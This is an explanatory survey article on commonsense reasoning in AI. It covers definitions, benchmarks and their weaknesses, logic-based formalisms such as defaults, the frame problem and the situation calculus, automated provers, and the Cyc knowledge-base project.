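# Surveys of commonsense reasoning in AI: achievements, persistent difficulties and recurring challenges

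## What commonsense reasoning is and how surveys have judged it

Commonsense reasoning means drawing ordinary conclusions about everyday situations from commonsense knowledge, the facts and expectations that nearly all adults share and seldom state. People use it to work out what happens to a glass when someone drops it and why its owner might be upset. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have tried to build this ability into machines since 1959. For most of that time, they had more success with narrow expert tasks, such as playing Go or diagnosing infectious diseases.

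*Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence* (Davis and Marcus, 2015) opens with questions that sound silly. Is Prince William taller than his baby son? Could a polyester shirt go into a salad? If someone sticks a pin into a carrot, does the hole end up in the carrot or the pin? Almost everyone knows the answers without having read them in a book or needing an explanation.

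The questions matter because they come up often in ordinary tasks. A reader who learns that somebody pulled a pin out of a carrot and "it had a hole" takes "it" to be the carrot, although the grammar allows the pin. Translation raises the same problem. German has one verb for a person who is working and another for a machine that is working, and in June 2015 Google Translate chose correctly between them for an electrician and a telephone in short sentences. When Davis and Marcus added a few words between the noun and the verb (the electrician who came to fix the telephone, the telephone on the desk), the program used the machine verb for the electrician and the human verb for the telephone. That version of the program was replaced long ago, but the example shows that a system can translate short sentences correctly by relying on which words tend to appear near each other, and that this method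 can fail when other words come between them.

Understanding stories requires longer chains of inference. In *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference*, Storks, Gao and Chai (2019) borrow an example from Marvin Minsky in which Jack needs money, shakes his piggy bank and is disappointed to hear nothing. The reader has to supply the unstated facts that a piggy bank holds coins and that coins are metal and rattle against a hard container, then infer from the silence that there are no coins.

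Vision requires similar inferences. Davis and Marcus point out that people looking at a photograph of a kitchen assume there is a table under the tablecloth and pegs behind the hanging scissors, though they can see neither. Mistakes are more serious in robots. A robot waiter should not pour wine into a glass with a dead cockroach at the bottom, and a cleaning robot that meets the cat should neither run it over nor put it away on a shelf.

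### Definitions by content and by use

The usual starting point is the computer scientist John McCarthy's *Programs with Common Sense* (1959), which proposed an "advice taker", a program that would work on sentences in a formal language. People would improve its behaviour without rewriting its code, by telling it facts about its situation and what they wanted from it, much as they instruct one another. McCarthy held that a program has common sense if it deduces for itself "a sufficiently wide class of immediate consequences" of what it already knows and what anyone tells it. This definition covers how far the program should reason but does not specify what it should know about.

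Davis (2017), in *Logical Formalizations of Commonsense Reasoning*, defines commonsense knowledge by its content, as roughly what a typical seven-year-old knows about the world. This includes knowledge of time and space, physical objects and substances, plants and animals, people and their minds, and society at large. Davis excludes what schools teach explicitly, and most specialised facts, conventions and word meanings. For example, the definition covers the fact that people play cards for fun but not the fact that a king beats a jack.

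An engineer can use a list of topics like this to decide what knowledge to put into a machine, but the list doesn't cover when the machine should use that knowledge or for what. Davis also sets aside differences of place, class and culture, and admits he has in mind a middle-class, urban, English-speaking child of the 21st century.

Brachman and Levesque (2021), in *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, define common sense as the ability to use ordinary knowledge from experience effectively to reach ordinary practical goals. In their account, knowing obvious facts, such as whether a wheelbarrow weighs more than a grizzly bear, is not enough. A person must also apply the right background knowledge at the right moment, which comes when a routine breaks down. A driver on the way to work hardly thinks until something odd happens on the road. The driver then uses common sense to find a quick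 explanation or a next step, and turns to slower analysis only if that fails. Brachman and Levesque describe many AI programs as "fact calculators", which turn facts into more facts when a user presses the button and do nothing with the result.

This definition also has gaps. It does not specify which knowledge counts as ordinary, and it is hard to turn into a test, since a list of correct answers cannot show whether a system would act sensibly when its plans go wrong. It fits some simple cases badly too. In one of Davis's examples, a passage says that the *Mona Lisa* vanished, and readers have to infer that someone stole it. They use common sense to do so, but it is hard to name the practical goal. *Current and Future Challenges in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (Delgrande, Glimm and colleagues, 2023) gives both definitions. That seems reasonable, because one describes the subject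 matter and the other sets the standard for mastering it.

### Knowledge and reasoning

Answering the carrot question takes both knowledge and reasoning. A person probably applies a general expectation about pushing sharp, hard things into softer ones, rather than recalling a fact about pins and carrots.

One tradition in AI keeps knowledge separate from reasoning. A knowledge base stores facts and rules in a form that a program can search and reason with, and a separate set of procedures draws the conclusions. According to Delgrande and colleagues, this separation lets an engineer correct a fact without changing the procedures, and in principle lets the program show which facts and steps led to its answer.

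A language model has no such division. It is a neural network that developers train to predict text, and it can then answer questions and carry out tasks. The numerical settings that store whatever it has learned about carrots also produce its answers. A reasoning model is a language model further trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers.

Choi (2022), in *The Curious Case of Commonsense Intelligence*, doubts that there is a sharp line between knowledge and reasoning. Suppose that Gary stacks kindling and logs and drops some matches. To conclude that Gary wants a fire, a reader uses remembered knowledge of what people do with kindling. Conclusions that people draw often enough also become part of what they remember. If Choi is right, it will often be hard to tell whether a system that fails such a question lacked a fact or did not apply one.

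Everyday conclusions can also change with new information. Choi discusses a drawing by the psychologist Roger Shepard of two monsters running through a tunnel. Viewers see a chase, with menace on one face and fear on the other, although the two faces are identical. They would abandon this interpretation if they learned that the monsters were practising a dance. Researchers call this plausible reasoning, which means drawing conclusions that are reasonable given the available facts but may have to be withdrawn when more facts emerge. In standard logic, by contrast, a valid deduction stays valid whatever facts are added. McCarthy's definition mentions only deduction, so it covers only part of how people reason.

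### Common sense, encyclopaedic facts and tests

Researchers compare systems on benchmarks, fixed sets of test items with an answer key. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) describes several for common sense. CommonsenseQA has about 12,000 multiple-choice questions on everyday knowledge, PIQA has 21,000 on everyday actions and what objects are for, and HellaSwag asks for the most plausible sentence to complete a paragraph. To interpret a score, researchers need to compare it with the score from guessing, which is half right when there are two choices, and with a human baseline, the score of a sample of people on the same benchmark. *Watson & Holmes* names the lack of consistent human baselines as a common fault.

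What the items measure is also less clear than it looks. Storks and colleagues separate commonsense knowledge, which people leave unsaid because it is obvious, from "common knowledge", the well-known facts that people do state, such as that canine distemper is a disease of domestic animals. Do, Li and colleagues (2024) make a similar distinction in *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?* "Mountains are high" is common sense, while the height of Mount Fuji in metres is something people look up in reference books. The two features that best distinguished the kinds were whether people can get the knowledge from their own experience and whether it rests only on shared belief, without proof or a written rule.

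Do and colleagues then had three trained annotators sort 100 questions from each of two benchmarks. About 27% of the CommonsenseQA questions and 56% of those from its successor, CommonsenseQA 2.0, depended on reference knowledge. One CommonsenseQA 2.0 question, for example, is about whether male seahorses give birth. On a larger sample of 300 questions from each benchmark, three of four language models of the time scored roughly 4 to 7 points lower on the commonsense questions than on the others, while ChatGPT showed no consistent gap. The samples are small, and annotators can reasonably differ over how to classify a question. Even with a margin of error of about ten points, though, at least close to half of CommonsenseQA 2.0 appears to test something other than common sense.

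Common sense may vary between countries, although Storks and colleagues expected commonsense knowledge to be roughly the same in all people. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a test item in which Bob has paid for Charlie's college education, Charlie acts as though it never happened, and the reader must work out which of them is "hurt" or "ungrateful". The item may work less well in a country where college is nearly free. *Do LLMs exhibit the same commonsense capabilities across languages?* (2025) compares five families of language models in English, Dutch, Spanish and Valencian, and reports marked differences between languages in how well the models' text agreed with common sense.

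### How the question changed

Until the mid-2010s, most reviewers asked how to represent common sense, or how to put everyday knowledge into a form that a machine can reason with. Davis and Marcus credited the field with solid theories in four areas, including time and categories, but also listed five obstacles. Two years later, Davis judged time to be the only domain where representation was nearly solved. Most successful applications of AI avoided commonsense knowledge altogether.

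Measurement was in a worse state. Davis and Marcus wrote in 2015 that there were essentially no agreed benchmarks, even though Davis had spent a month of 2010 writing items for one, the Winograd Schema Challenge, which the computer scientist Hector Levesque had proposed that year. A Winograd schema is a pair of near-identical sentences in which changing a word or phrase changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too large", "it" refers to the trophy. Changing "large" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase.

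After 2015, researchers turned to the question of how to test common sense and rapidly built benchmarks. Storks and colleagues show that most of the earlier benchmarks were small, while some later ones had more than 100,000 items, enough to train neural networks. *Commonsense Knowledge Reasoning and Generation with Pre-trained Language Models* (Bhargava and Ng, 2022) reviewed what language models had learned from plain text and how well they could use it on the new tasks.

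Scores rose quickly, and language models passed 90% on Winograd schemas by 2019. Kocijan and colleagues concluded that solving the schemas is not the same as being able to reason with common sense. Their verdict carries some weight because they had good reason to value the result. The group includes two people who helped to create the challenge and the researcher whose system first did much better than chance on it. Davis returned to the subject in *Benchmarks for Automated Commonsense Reasoning* (2023), a survey of 139 benchmarks. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) summarises the faults he described: noisy labels, narrow coverage and uncertainty about what the tests measure.

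By 2026 the puzzle was why models that do very well on hard problems still get easy ones wrong. *BrainBench* (March 2026) is a set of 100 brainteasers meant to be trivial for people. The best of eight leading models got 80.3% right, and accuracy in the hardest categories averaged 40%. *BrainBench* attributes the errors to shortcuts that work in most contexts rather than to missing knowledge.

*Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (October 2026) compares everyday reasoning with formal logic. People often draw conclusions that formal logic does not support. A child who hears "if you tidy your room, you can watch television" concludes that there will be no television without tidying, which does not strictly follow. Reasoning models were close to perfect where everyday and formal reasoning agree, but they matched everyday reasoning much less well where the two diverge. Results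 like this make it unsafe to infer a model's common sense from its record in mathematics.

| Review | Year | Scope | Overall verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davis and Marcus | 2015 | The whole field, from logic to web mining | Real progress in four areas, slow progress overall |
| Davis | 2017 | Everyday knowledge in formal logic | Only time is close to solved; the work is mostly theoretical |
| Storks and colleagues | 2019 | Benchmarks, resources and methods in language processing | Some scores near or above human level; how much they mean is in dispute |
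| Choi | 2022 | Approaches that use language in place of logic | Considerable progress, but "far from solved" |
| Kocijan and colleagues | 2022 | The Winograd Schema Challenge | Machines beat the test without settling the question behind it |
| Bhargava and Ng | 2022 | Language models on commonsense tasks | Training on plain text is a breakthrough; weaknesses remain |
| Davis | 2023 | 139 commonsense benchmarks | Many are noisy, narrow or unclear in aim |
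| Delgrande and colleagues | 2023 | Knowledge representation as a field | It has produced no commonsense reasoner of real breadth |
| Anand and colleagues | 2026 | More than 300 papers on reasoning in language models | A "family of scaffolded behaviors", often brittle and hard to compare |

All nine reviews in the table reach cautious verdicts, but these verdicts are not fully independent. Davis wrote or co-wrote four of the reviews, and Delgrande and colleagues acknowledge taking several of their points from Davis's 2017 survey. Eight of the nine also came out before reasoning models were in wide use. The exception, by Anand and colleagues, gives little space to common sense. Its count by topic lists ten papers on common sense and 27 on mathematics, and the commonsense experiments it tabulates used models from 2024 or earlier, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The reviews are a good guide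 to what the problems are, but evidence of how well current systems cope with them has to come mostly from newer experiments.

### Where researchers disagree

There are four main views on how a machine could acquire common sense. In the tradition from McCarthy to Davis, experts analyse everyday domains and write the knowledge down in logic. Douglas Lenat, who started the Cyc project in 1984, emphasised quantity, and others have since collected everyday facts on a large scale from volunteers and the web. A more recent view is that large language models acquire common sense as a by-product of training on enough text. Sceptics answer that the central problems remain unsolved whichever method is in fashion. Some researchers combine approaches. Choi's group, for example, trained a language model called COMET on a collection of 1.3 million everyday facts and rules.

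The surveys disagree on four questions, and there is now evidence on each. Do benchmark scores measure common sense? When a model gets an everyday question wrong, does it lack the knowledge or fail to use it? How reliable are models on easy questions and rare cases? And can a machine learn common sense about the physical world from text and video, without handling objects?

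## The case for writing common sense down in logic

McCarthy's method is to write everyday knowledge as sentences in a formal language. The main argument for it is that each sentence has a definite meaning, independent of any one task. A person can read, check and correct the sentence, and a program can combine it with others to answer questions that its writer did not anticipate.

Davis takes an example from a biology textbook. When the water in a lake falls, the lake may split in two, and the animals in each half may in time become separate species. A reader can see that this could happen to fish, jellyfish or octopuses but is unlikely to happen to otters, penguins or frogs, which can cross land. The reader can also work backwards and infer that an unnamed creature that split into two species this way probably lives in water. A few general statements about lakes, land and movement support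 both conclusions, so nobody has to prepare a separate answer for each animal.

Logic also works well when details are missing. If someone shakes a closed can half full of sand, a program can derive from general facts about closed containers that the sand stays in the can. A simulation would need the shape and starting position of every grain, and would have to trace every collision between grains.

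How much such examples prove depends on what a logical theory is for, and Davis distinguishes three claims one could make for it. The most ambitious is that a machine could store the theory's sentences and reason by proving theorems from them. A more modest claim is that the machine would use the same concepts but reason in another way, such as by analogy. The most cautious is that the theory describes what anyone must know to do the task, and leaves open how a machine stores or uses that knowledge. The objection that neural networks do not prove theorems counts only against the first claim, but a theory that supports only the third gives an engineer much less to build with.

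Davis and Marcus list four areas in which a well-understood theory covers a broad range of everyday inferences: categories, time, action and change, and the direction in which quantities change.

### Categories and their exceptions

A taxonomy records which individuals belong to which categories, and which categories fall within others. If Lassie is a dog, all dogs are mammals and all mammals are furry, then Lassie is furry. Researchers call this inheritance. It lets an engineer state once that mammals are furry instead of repeating it for dogs, cats and every individual pet.

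Most everyday generalisations, however, have exceptions. Birds fly, but penguins do not. If an engineer writes "all birds fly" in standard logic and then adds a penguin that cannot fly, the knowledge base contradicts itself, and in standard logic any conclusion follows from a contradiction. Listing the exceptions inside the rule does not help much, because the list has no natural end (ostriches, dead birds, birds in small cages) and the program would have to prove that a given bird is none of these before concluding that it flies.

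The usual remedy is a default, a rule that applies unless there is evidence that the case is unusual:

```
X is a bird     if  X is a penguin
X flies         if  X is a bird, and there is no proof that X is abnormal
X is abnormal   if  X is a penguin
```

Suppose the only fact the program has about Tweety is that Tweety is a bird. It tries to prove that Tweety is abnormal, fails, and infers that Tweety flies. If someone then adds that Tweety is a penguin, the program can prove that Tweety is abnormal, so it withdraws the conclusion without anyone having to edit the rule about birds.

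Basu (2019), in *Conversational AI*, uses a slightly fuller version, which also requires that there be no proof that Tweety cannot fly. This allows for weak exceptions, which only block the default so that the program draws no conclusion about flying, and strong exceptions, which let it conclude that Tweety cannot fly. The three rules above treat penguins as a weak exception, so an engineer who wants the program to conclude that penguins cannot fly must add another rule for that.

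Default logic, which Raymond Reiter published in 1980, gives such rules a general form. If the program knows A and cannot prove that B is false, it may conclude C. For Tweety, A is "Tweety is a bird", while B and C are both "Tweety flies". McCarthy's alternative, circumscription, reaches similar conclusions by assuming that as few things are abnormal as the known facts allow.

Defaults can also conflict. *Extending Automated Deduction for Commonsense Reasoning* (Tammet, 2020) repeats the standard example of Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. If Quakers are typically pacifists and Republicans typically are not, a cautious program should draw neither conclusion. In other cases, one rule should take priority. Material objects normally do not fly, birds normally do, and penguins do not. Following the rule for the narrowest category is sensible here, since it gives the right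 answer for a stone, a robin and a penguin.

Taxonomies are widely used in practice. Delgrande and colleagues cite SNOMED CT, a vocabulary for health records that has more than 350,000 concepts and is used in more than 80 countries. Automated reasoners help work out which concepts fall under which others. SNOMED CT covers specialist knowledge, however, and everyday categories are often less tidy. Davis describes how hard it is to decide what counts as one book in a library catalogue, given that *Moby-Dick* exists in many copies, editions and translations.

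### Time

Reasoning about time often comes down to simple arithmetic. In an example from Davis and Marcus, Mozart was born earlier than Beethoven and died younger, so Mozart must have died first. The proof adds two inequalities:

```
birth(Mozart)                   <  birth(Beethoven)
lifespan(Mozart)                <  lifespan(Beethoven)
birth(Mozart)+lifespan(Mozart)  <  birth(Beethoven)+lifespan(Beethoven)
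```

Date of birth plus lifespan gives date of death, so the last line means that Mozart died before Beethoven, and the program can infer this without any actual dates. If Mozart had lived longer than Beethoven, the two inequalities would point in opposite directions and would not show who died first. Almost all inferences in this area reduce to small systems of linear inequalities like this one.

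Programs can also reason about whole periods of time. In 1983 the computer scientist James Allen listed 13 possible relations between two intervals, such as one coming before, overlapping or starting together with the other. Given how interval A relates to B and how B relates to C, a 13-by-13 table shows how A can relate to C. Suppose a speech starts when dinner starts but ends sooner, and dinner ends as the dancing starts. The table then shows only one possibility, that the speech ends before the dancing starts. For other pairs of relations, it shows several.

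Translating ordinary language into the inequalities is harder. Writers often leave readers to infer the order of events, and in 2015 programs could not date the events in news stories with high accuracy.

### Action and change

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes introduced the situation calculus in 1969 to reason about the effects of actions. A situation is a moment in a possible course of events. A fluent is anything that can vary between situations, such as whether one block is on another. Each possible action leads from one situation to a new one, so a program can compare where different plans would lead.

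Suppose a program has to put block C on block B, where B and C are on the table and block A is on B. The program has a precondition rule (a person can move a block only if nothing is on top of it, and can put it only on the table or on another block with a clear top) and an effect rule (after someone puts x on y, x is on y). B is not clear, so the program first moves A to the table. By the effect rule, A is now on the table. The next step is to put C on B, which requires C to be clear. C was clear before A moved, and any person would assume that it still is, but this does not follow from either rule, so the program cannot rule out that moving A made something land on C.

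A theory of action must cover everything that an action leaves unchanged, a requirement McCarthy and Hayes called the frame problem. One method is to write frame axioms, such as "moving A to the table does not put anything on C". With m types of action and n fluents there are m × n pairs, and most pairs need an axiom because most actions leave most things unchanged. A household robot with 100 actions and 200 fluents could need nearly 20,000 axioms. Adding one more fluent, such as the colour of a cup, could require another 100, each stating that a particular action, such as opening a door, does not change it. Davis notes that frame axioms also make reasoning cumbersome, since a large part of each proof goes into carrying unchanged facts from one situation to the next.

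Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed in 1987 that a single default, "things stay as they are unless something abnormal happens", can fail. In their example, now known as the Yale shooting problem, someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at Fred. The sensible prediction is that the gun stays loaded during the wait and Fred dies. But the rules also permit an outcome in which the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and Fred survives. Each outcome contains just one abnormal change after the loading, so the default does not favor the sensible one.

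Reiter's remedy was the successor-state axiom. Instead of writing an axiom for each combination of action and fluent, the engineer writes one for each fluent, covering everything that can change it:

```
F is true after action a  if and only if
    a makes F true,
    or F was true before a, and a does not make F false
```

For the fluent "x is on y", and any action that is possible in the situation, this becomes:

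```
x is on y after action a  if and only if
    a is "put x on y",
    or x was on y before a, and a is not "put x on z" for any z other than y
```

The program can now infer that C is still clear, because nothing was on it before A moved and the action put nothing there. It can also infer that B is clear, because the action moved A from B to somewhere else. It can therefore complete the plan by putting C on B. For the household robot, 200 successor-state axioms replace nearly 20,000 frame axioms, and each successor-state axiom mentions only the actions that affect its fluent.

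This shortcut assumes that the axiom covers every cause of change. If a cat can knock A off B, the axiom for "on" gives the wrong answer until someone adds that cause. Davis accepts that researchers have solved the frame problem for theories with a highly regular structure. When the causal rules do not fit the standard form, experts still have to write the frame axioms by hand.

Davis and Marcus list five conditions under which researchers largely understand how to predict and plan. Ordinary life often breaks them:

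| Condition | An everyday case that breaks it |
|---|---|
| Events happen one at a time, and only their start and end matter | A full cup that spills while someone carries it across the room |
| Every change results from an event | Soup that gradually cools while nobody touches it |
| The starting state and the event fully determine the outcome | Tossing a coin |
| There is only one actor, apart from outside events | Two people carrying a sofa |
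| The reasoner knows, or can work out, everything relevant | Looking for lost keys |

Researchers know a good deal about how to relax these conditions. The main applications have been in high-level planning and, to some extent, in robotics.

Stories need a different treatment, because they often leave the order of events vague and seldom require the reader to compare plans. Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot designed the event calculus for them in 1986. It uses a single timeline and records which events happen and which fluents each event starts or ends. If Ann puts the milk in the fridge at eight and Ben takes it out at ten, the milk is in the fridge at nine, because no event in between has ended that state. The event calculus can also represent gradual change, such as a hot-air balloon rising while its heater is on and sinking while it is off. But its single timeline makes it unsuitable for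 planning, which requires comparing alternatives.

Neither calculus removes the difficulty that McCarthy named the qualification problem in 1977. To start a car, a driver needs the key, fuel and a charged battery. There must also be no chewing gum in the ignition and no potato in the tailpipe. The list of conditions has no obvious end, so a driver could never finish checking them. It seems natural to have the program assume by default that the car will start unless it has evidence to the contrary, but, as with the frame problem, the defaults must be designed carefully to give the right results.

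Researchers have also largely not worked out how a program could connect descriptions of an action at different levels. Davis and Marcus imagine someone cooking for a partner's parents. This activity can be described as getting to know the parents, making pasta primavera, chopping a zucchini or lowering a knife at about a foot per second. People see at once that slicing off a finger while chopping would spoil the evening with the parents.

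### The direction of change

Qualitative reasoning deals with whether quantities rise, fall or stay the same, without saying by how much. If the number of foxes falls, for example, fewer rabbits will die in the short term. In its simplest form, the sign calculus, the program represents a rise by +, a fall by − and no change by 0. It then adds the influences on a quantity:

| Influences | + | 0 | − |
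|---|---|---|---|
| **+** | + | + | ? |
| **0** | + | 0 | − |
| **−** | ? | − | − |

A question mark appears where influences oppose each other. Suppose a shop raises the price of bread and sells fewer loaves. The higher price increases revenue, while the lower sales reduce it. Since + and − have no definite sum, revenue might rise, fall or stay the same, and the program has to keep all three possibilities. Numbers would resolve the ambiguity. If the price rises by 10% and the number of loaves sold falls by 5%, revenue rises by 4.5%, because 1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045. But the method is attractive because it works without such numbers. With three possibilities for each ambiguity, five in a row could leave the program with as many as 243 possible histories.

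In other cases, signs are enough to predict what will happen. Davis gives the example of a weight that slides back and forth on a spring. When the weight is to the right of its resting point, the spring accelerates it to the left, and vice versa. If someone pulls the weight to the right and lets go, it moves left, passes the resting point because it is still moving, then slows, stops and comes back. The program can predict this repeated swing without knowing the mass of the weight or the stiffness of the spring, but not how long a swing will take.

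Engineers have used qualitative reasoning to analyse faults in the electrical systems of cars and to generate control strategies for printing. It works less well where shape matters. A basketball rolls smoothly in any direction, while an American football rolls smoothly only when its long axis is horizontal. To work this out, a program has to reason about three dimensions together, which it cannot do by tracking how quantities rise and fall.

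### Space, physical objects and other minds

Outside these four areas the results are patchier. The best-studied theory of space, the Region Connection Calculus, uses eight relations between regions, including separation, touching, overlap and containment. As with Allen's intervals, a table shows which relations can follow from which. For example, if the *Mona Lisa* is entirely outside the Louvre, and the Salon Carré is part of the Louvre, then the painting is not in the Salon Carré.

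Even slightly richer inferences are laborious to write in logic. Davis sets out a proof of something readers infer without noticing, that fish in the two halves of the divided lake can never meet. The proof needs eight premises besides the general axioms about space and motion. One of them, that a fish is always inside a lake, is "something of a cheat", since a fish can survive briefly out of water. The proof also covers only the original fish, whereas the textbook passage is about populations over many generations. Davis estimates that an adequate version would be four or five times as long.

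Researchers have formalised a handful of everyday conclusions about physics. Water flowing steadily into a closed bathtub will eventually overflow. No one can carve a wholly internal hollow in an object with a blade that starts outside it. Someone who wants to move several small objects can load them into a box and carry the box, as long as it stays upright. These theories can usefully skip the details of complicated events. When a child knocks down a tower of blocks, a program can conclude that the blocks end up on the floor nearby without following each collision. It does need axioms strong enough to rule out the blocks travelling somewhere distant on the way, and it has to assume that nothing from outside interferes. Davis, who wrote a good part of this small literature, calls it somewhat scattershot and sees no common framework in it.

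Theories of knowledge and belief usually rely on possible worlds, the ways things could be as far as a person knows. In a card game, John may not know whether Sara or Tom holds the king of spades. In one possible world Sara has it, and in another Tom does. John knows that one of them has the king because that is true in both worlds, but he does not know that Sara has it because that is true in only one. The same method covers what John knows about Sara's knowledge.

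The problem with this definition is that John must know everything that follows logically from what he knows, because it is true in all of his possible worlds. If he knows the axioms of arithmetic, he must also know every theorem that follows from them. Davis finds the alternatives no better. If the theory assumes nothing about people's ability to reason, it cannot predict what they will conclude. If it assumes their ability is limited, it implies that they will at some point miss an obvious step, and nobody has found a principled place to set the limit. Assuming that people reason perfectly is tolerable when modeling a card game, but not in a theory of teaching, which is about what people fail to understand.

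### Limits that the field itself reports

The most direct criticism comes from Davis and Marcus, who work on these theories themselves. They describe a large body of theory with disappointingly few practical applications. Over more than 20 years, work on qualitative reasoning about space had produced more than a thousand papers, but very few were relevant to any commonsense problem that might actually arise.

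They also object that researchers keep returning to the same few examples. One favourite is the puzzle of the muddy children, who must work out from one another's answers whether their own foreheads are dirty. Logicians have analysed a dozen versions of it in half a dozen logics. Yet no one knew how to represent the interaction between the characters in *The Godfather* when a film producer finds his horse's severed head in his bed and understands it as a threat.

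Davis concluded in 2017 that logic covered a "presumably extremely small" share of commonsense knowledge, and that the approach's practical influence was small and shrinking. Delgrande and colleagues, who support the approach, found six years later that it had still not produced a successful system of substantial breadth, even counting Cyc. In their view, researchers arguably still do not know how to fully represent and reason with "birds normally fly", despite all the work on defaults.

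One reason is computational. In first-order logic, the standard language for general statements about objects, a program can eventually prove any conclusion that follows from its premises, but it may search forever if the conclusion does not follow. Defaults make this worse, because the program can apply the rule about birds only if there is no proof that Tweety is abnormal, and it may never establish that no such proof exists. Answer set programming, a form of logic programming with defaults built in, usually avoids the problem by replacing general rules with all their instances for a limited set of individuals. Delgrande and colleagues report successful applications to train and course scheduling, where the trains and courses are known in advance, but a knowledge base about everyday life cannot be limited to a known set of individuals in this way.

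Davis defended the approach by arguing that many commonsense inferences were possible in logic and in no other known formalism. Language models have weakened that argument, since they now answer many everyday questions without explicit logic. But they do not provide a set of statements that a person can inspect and correct, so the original argument for writing knowledge down still has some force.

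### A reply from automated provers

Most developers of automated provers have avoided commonsense reasoning, but Tammet argues that researchers can extend the methods of existing provers to cover it. Tammet proposes keeping an ordinary first-order prover and changing how it treats the proofs it finds, rather than inventing another logic. The proposal has four main parts.

- **Contradictions.** Any large everyday knowledge base will contain some. The program discards every proof that makes no use of the question, so that a contradiction about cats cannot yield an answer about birds.
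- **Confidence.** Each statement has a number from 0 to 1, and the program multiplies the numbers along a proof. If it is 0.8 certain that Tweety is a bird, 0.9 that birds can fly and 0.7 that things that can fly are fast, then its confidence that Tweety is fast is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.504. A separate proof, from Tweety being in the air, might give 0.72. If the two are fully independent, the combined confidence is 0.504 + 0.72 − (0.504 × 0.72), or about 0.86.
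- **Evidence against.** The program also looks for proofs of the opposite answer, and subtracts their confidence.
- **Exceptions.** The program does not try to establish that no exception exists. It checks whether its search has already turned up a contrary conclusion from a more specific rule, and if so it drops the answer.

Confidence values cannot replace default rules. Most birds fly, but the exceptions are concentrated in a few species, so a high confidence that birds fly doesn't help a program reason about a penguin. The method for handling exceptions keeps the search manageable but makes the answers less certain, because a program that stops early may miss a fact that would have blocked its answer. Giving the program more time can therefore reduce the number of answers it returns. Tammet also admits that parts of the scheme are ad hoc, including the estimate of how independent two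 proofs are.

Even a better prover needs a knowledge base to reason with. Tammet examined several large ones and found that they mostly lacked what a small child knows, and did not appear to contain enough even for the standard example of birds and penguins. Tammet calls this a chicken-and-egg problem, because it is hard to build a good knowledge base without a reasoner to try it on. In *Knowledge Integration for Commonsense Reasoning with Default Logic*, Järv, Tammet and colleagues (2022) set out to build such a knowledge base automatically, using defaults and confidences to handle uncertain and contradictory facts. By 2023 the project had connected its prover to a program that translates English into logic. The combined system could solve short problems about exceptions and quantities, but its developers reported that it did very badly on most standard question-answering benchmarks.

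No logic-based system with broad common sense seems to have appeared since 2025 either. Tammet recommends a more promising approach, using machine learning to supply the knowledge and logic to draw conclusions from it. Delgrande and colleagues likewise expect that machine learning may become the main way to acquire default rules. Better everyday inference is still needed, since in the October 2026 comparison, reasoning models did worst where ordinary reasoning departs from formal logic. Whether a separate component for defaults would help such models is an open question.

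## The case for collecting everyday facts on a large scale

Tammet found that large knowledge bases mostly lack what a small child knows. One explanation is that researchers can already represent everyday facts well enough but have collected too few of them. Douglas Lenat took this view when he started Cyc in 1984. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) argued that AI researchers had understood enough about representation and inference for many years, "but no one has sat down and done it".

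Lenat and his co-authors expected a large store of facts to cure two weaknesses of the expert systems of the day, which were programs that imitated a specialist by following rules. First, these programs failed on problems their builders had not foreseen. People facing such problems fall back on more general knowledge or borrow an idea from another field, as when a doctor thinks of an infection as an invading army to contain. Second, expert systems were laborious to extend. They thought a large store would make this easier, because someone who has already described lions can describe tigers by copying the entry and changing the details. If so, most of the work comes at the start, and each addition makes the next one easier.

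Later projects also tried to collect many facts, but they used cheaper sources than experts, first volunteers and programs that read the web, and then neural networks.

### Cyc and the encyclopaedia

The original plan was to represent by hand about 400 articles from a one-volume desk encyclopaedia, chosen to be as different from one another as possible. From 1988 to 1993, a team of 10 to 50 people would then add the other 30,000 or so articles by copying and editing existing entries. The entry for Britannia metal, for example, would begin as a copy of the entry for pewter.

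The articles mattered mainly for what they left unsaid. For each one, the staff were to:

1. write what the article states in Cyc's formal language
2. move each fact up to the most general category for which it is true
3. write down what a reader must already know to understand it, and treat those facts in the same way
4. add whatever a reader infers between one sentence and the next
5. collect questions that a reader could now answer, and fill the gap whenever Cyc gets one wrong.

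Step 3 could in principle go on forever, since each background fact relies on other background facts. Lenat and colleagues found that it soon ended in basic facts about human motives, economics and everyday physics.

The first article they tried was about coke, the fuel, which the encyclopaedia calls hard, grey and porous. Coke is hard compared with coal but not with steel, so they had to record its hardness relative to other solid fuels. The statement that grebes, a kind of water bird, have small wings was harder to interpret. The team found six possible meanings, such as that the wings are short in absolute terms or short compared with the bird's other parts. The intended meaning was that grebes have small wings for their body size compared with other aquatic birds.

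After a decade and about 100 person-years of work, Cyc had roughly a million hand-written axioms covering 100,000 concepts. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives some examples: people have to be awake to eat; nobody can remember events that have not happened yet; and half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Cyc treats such statements as defaults and assigns each to one or more contexts, so "people cannot usually see one another's hearts" need not hold during heart surgery.

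Lenat called the exact number of assertions a "red herring". Cyc had about a thousand occupations at the time. It needed one rule that few people have both of any two occupations unless one is a kind of the other, plus about a thousand statements such as "surgeons are doctors". Without the rule, it would have needed about a million more statements, such as "surgeons are rarely masons". A small knowledge base with good general rules may therefore cover more than a large one without them, so comparing collections by size is risky.

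The team also changed how it looked for facts. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes staff reading random pieces of text to find places where the writer relied on the reader's common sense. One example is "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet." Readers know that "its" refers to the horse, and that it would refer to the barn if "roof" replaced "head". The staff would extract the facts that horses have heads and that barns have roofs but no heads. They would then generalise as far as they safely could, to "animals have heads" and "anything with a head has only one", and allow for exceptions such as the hydra.

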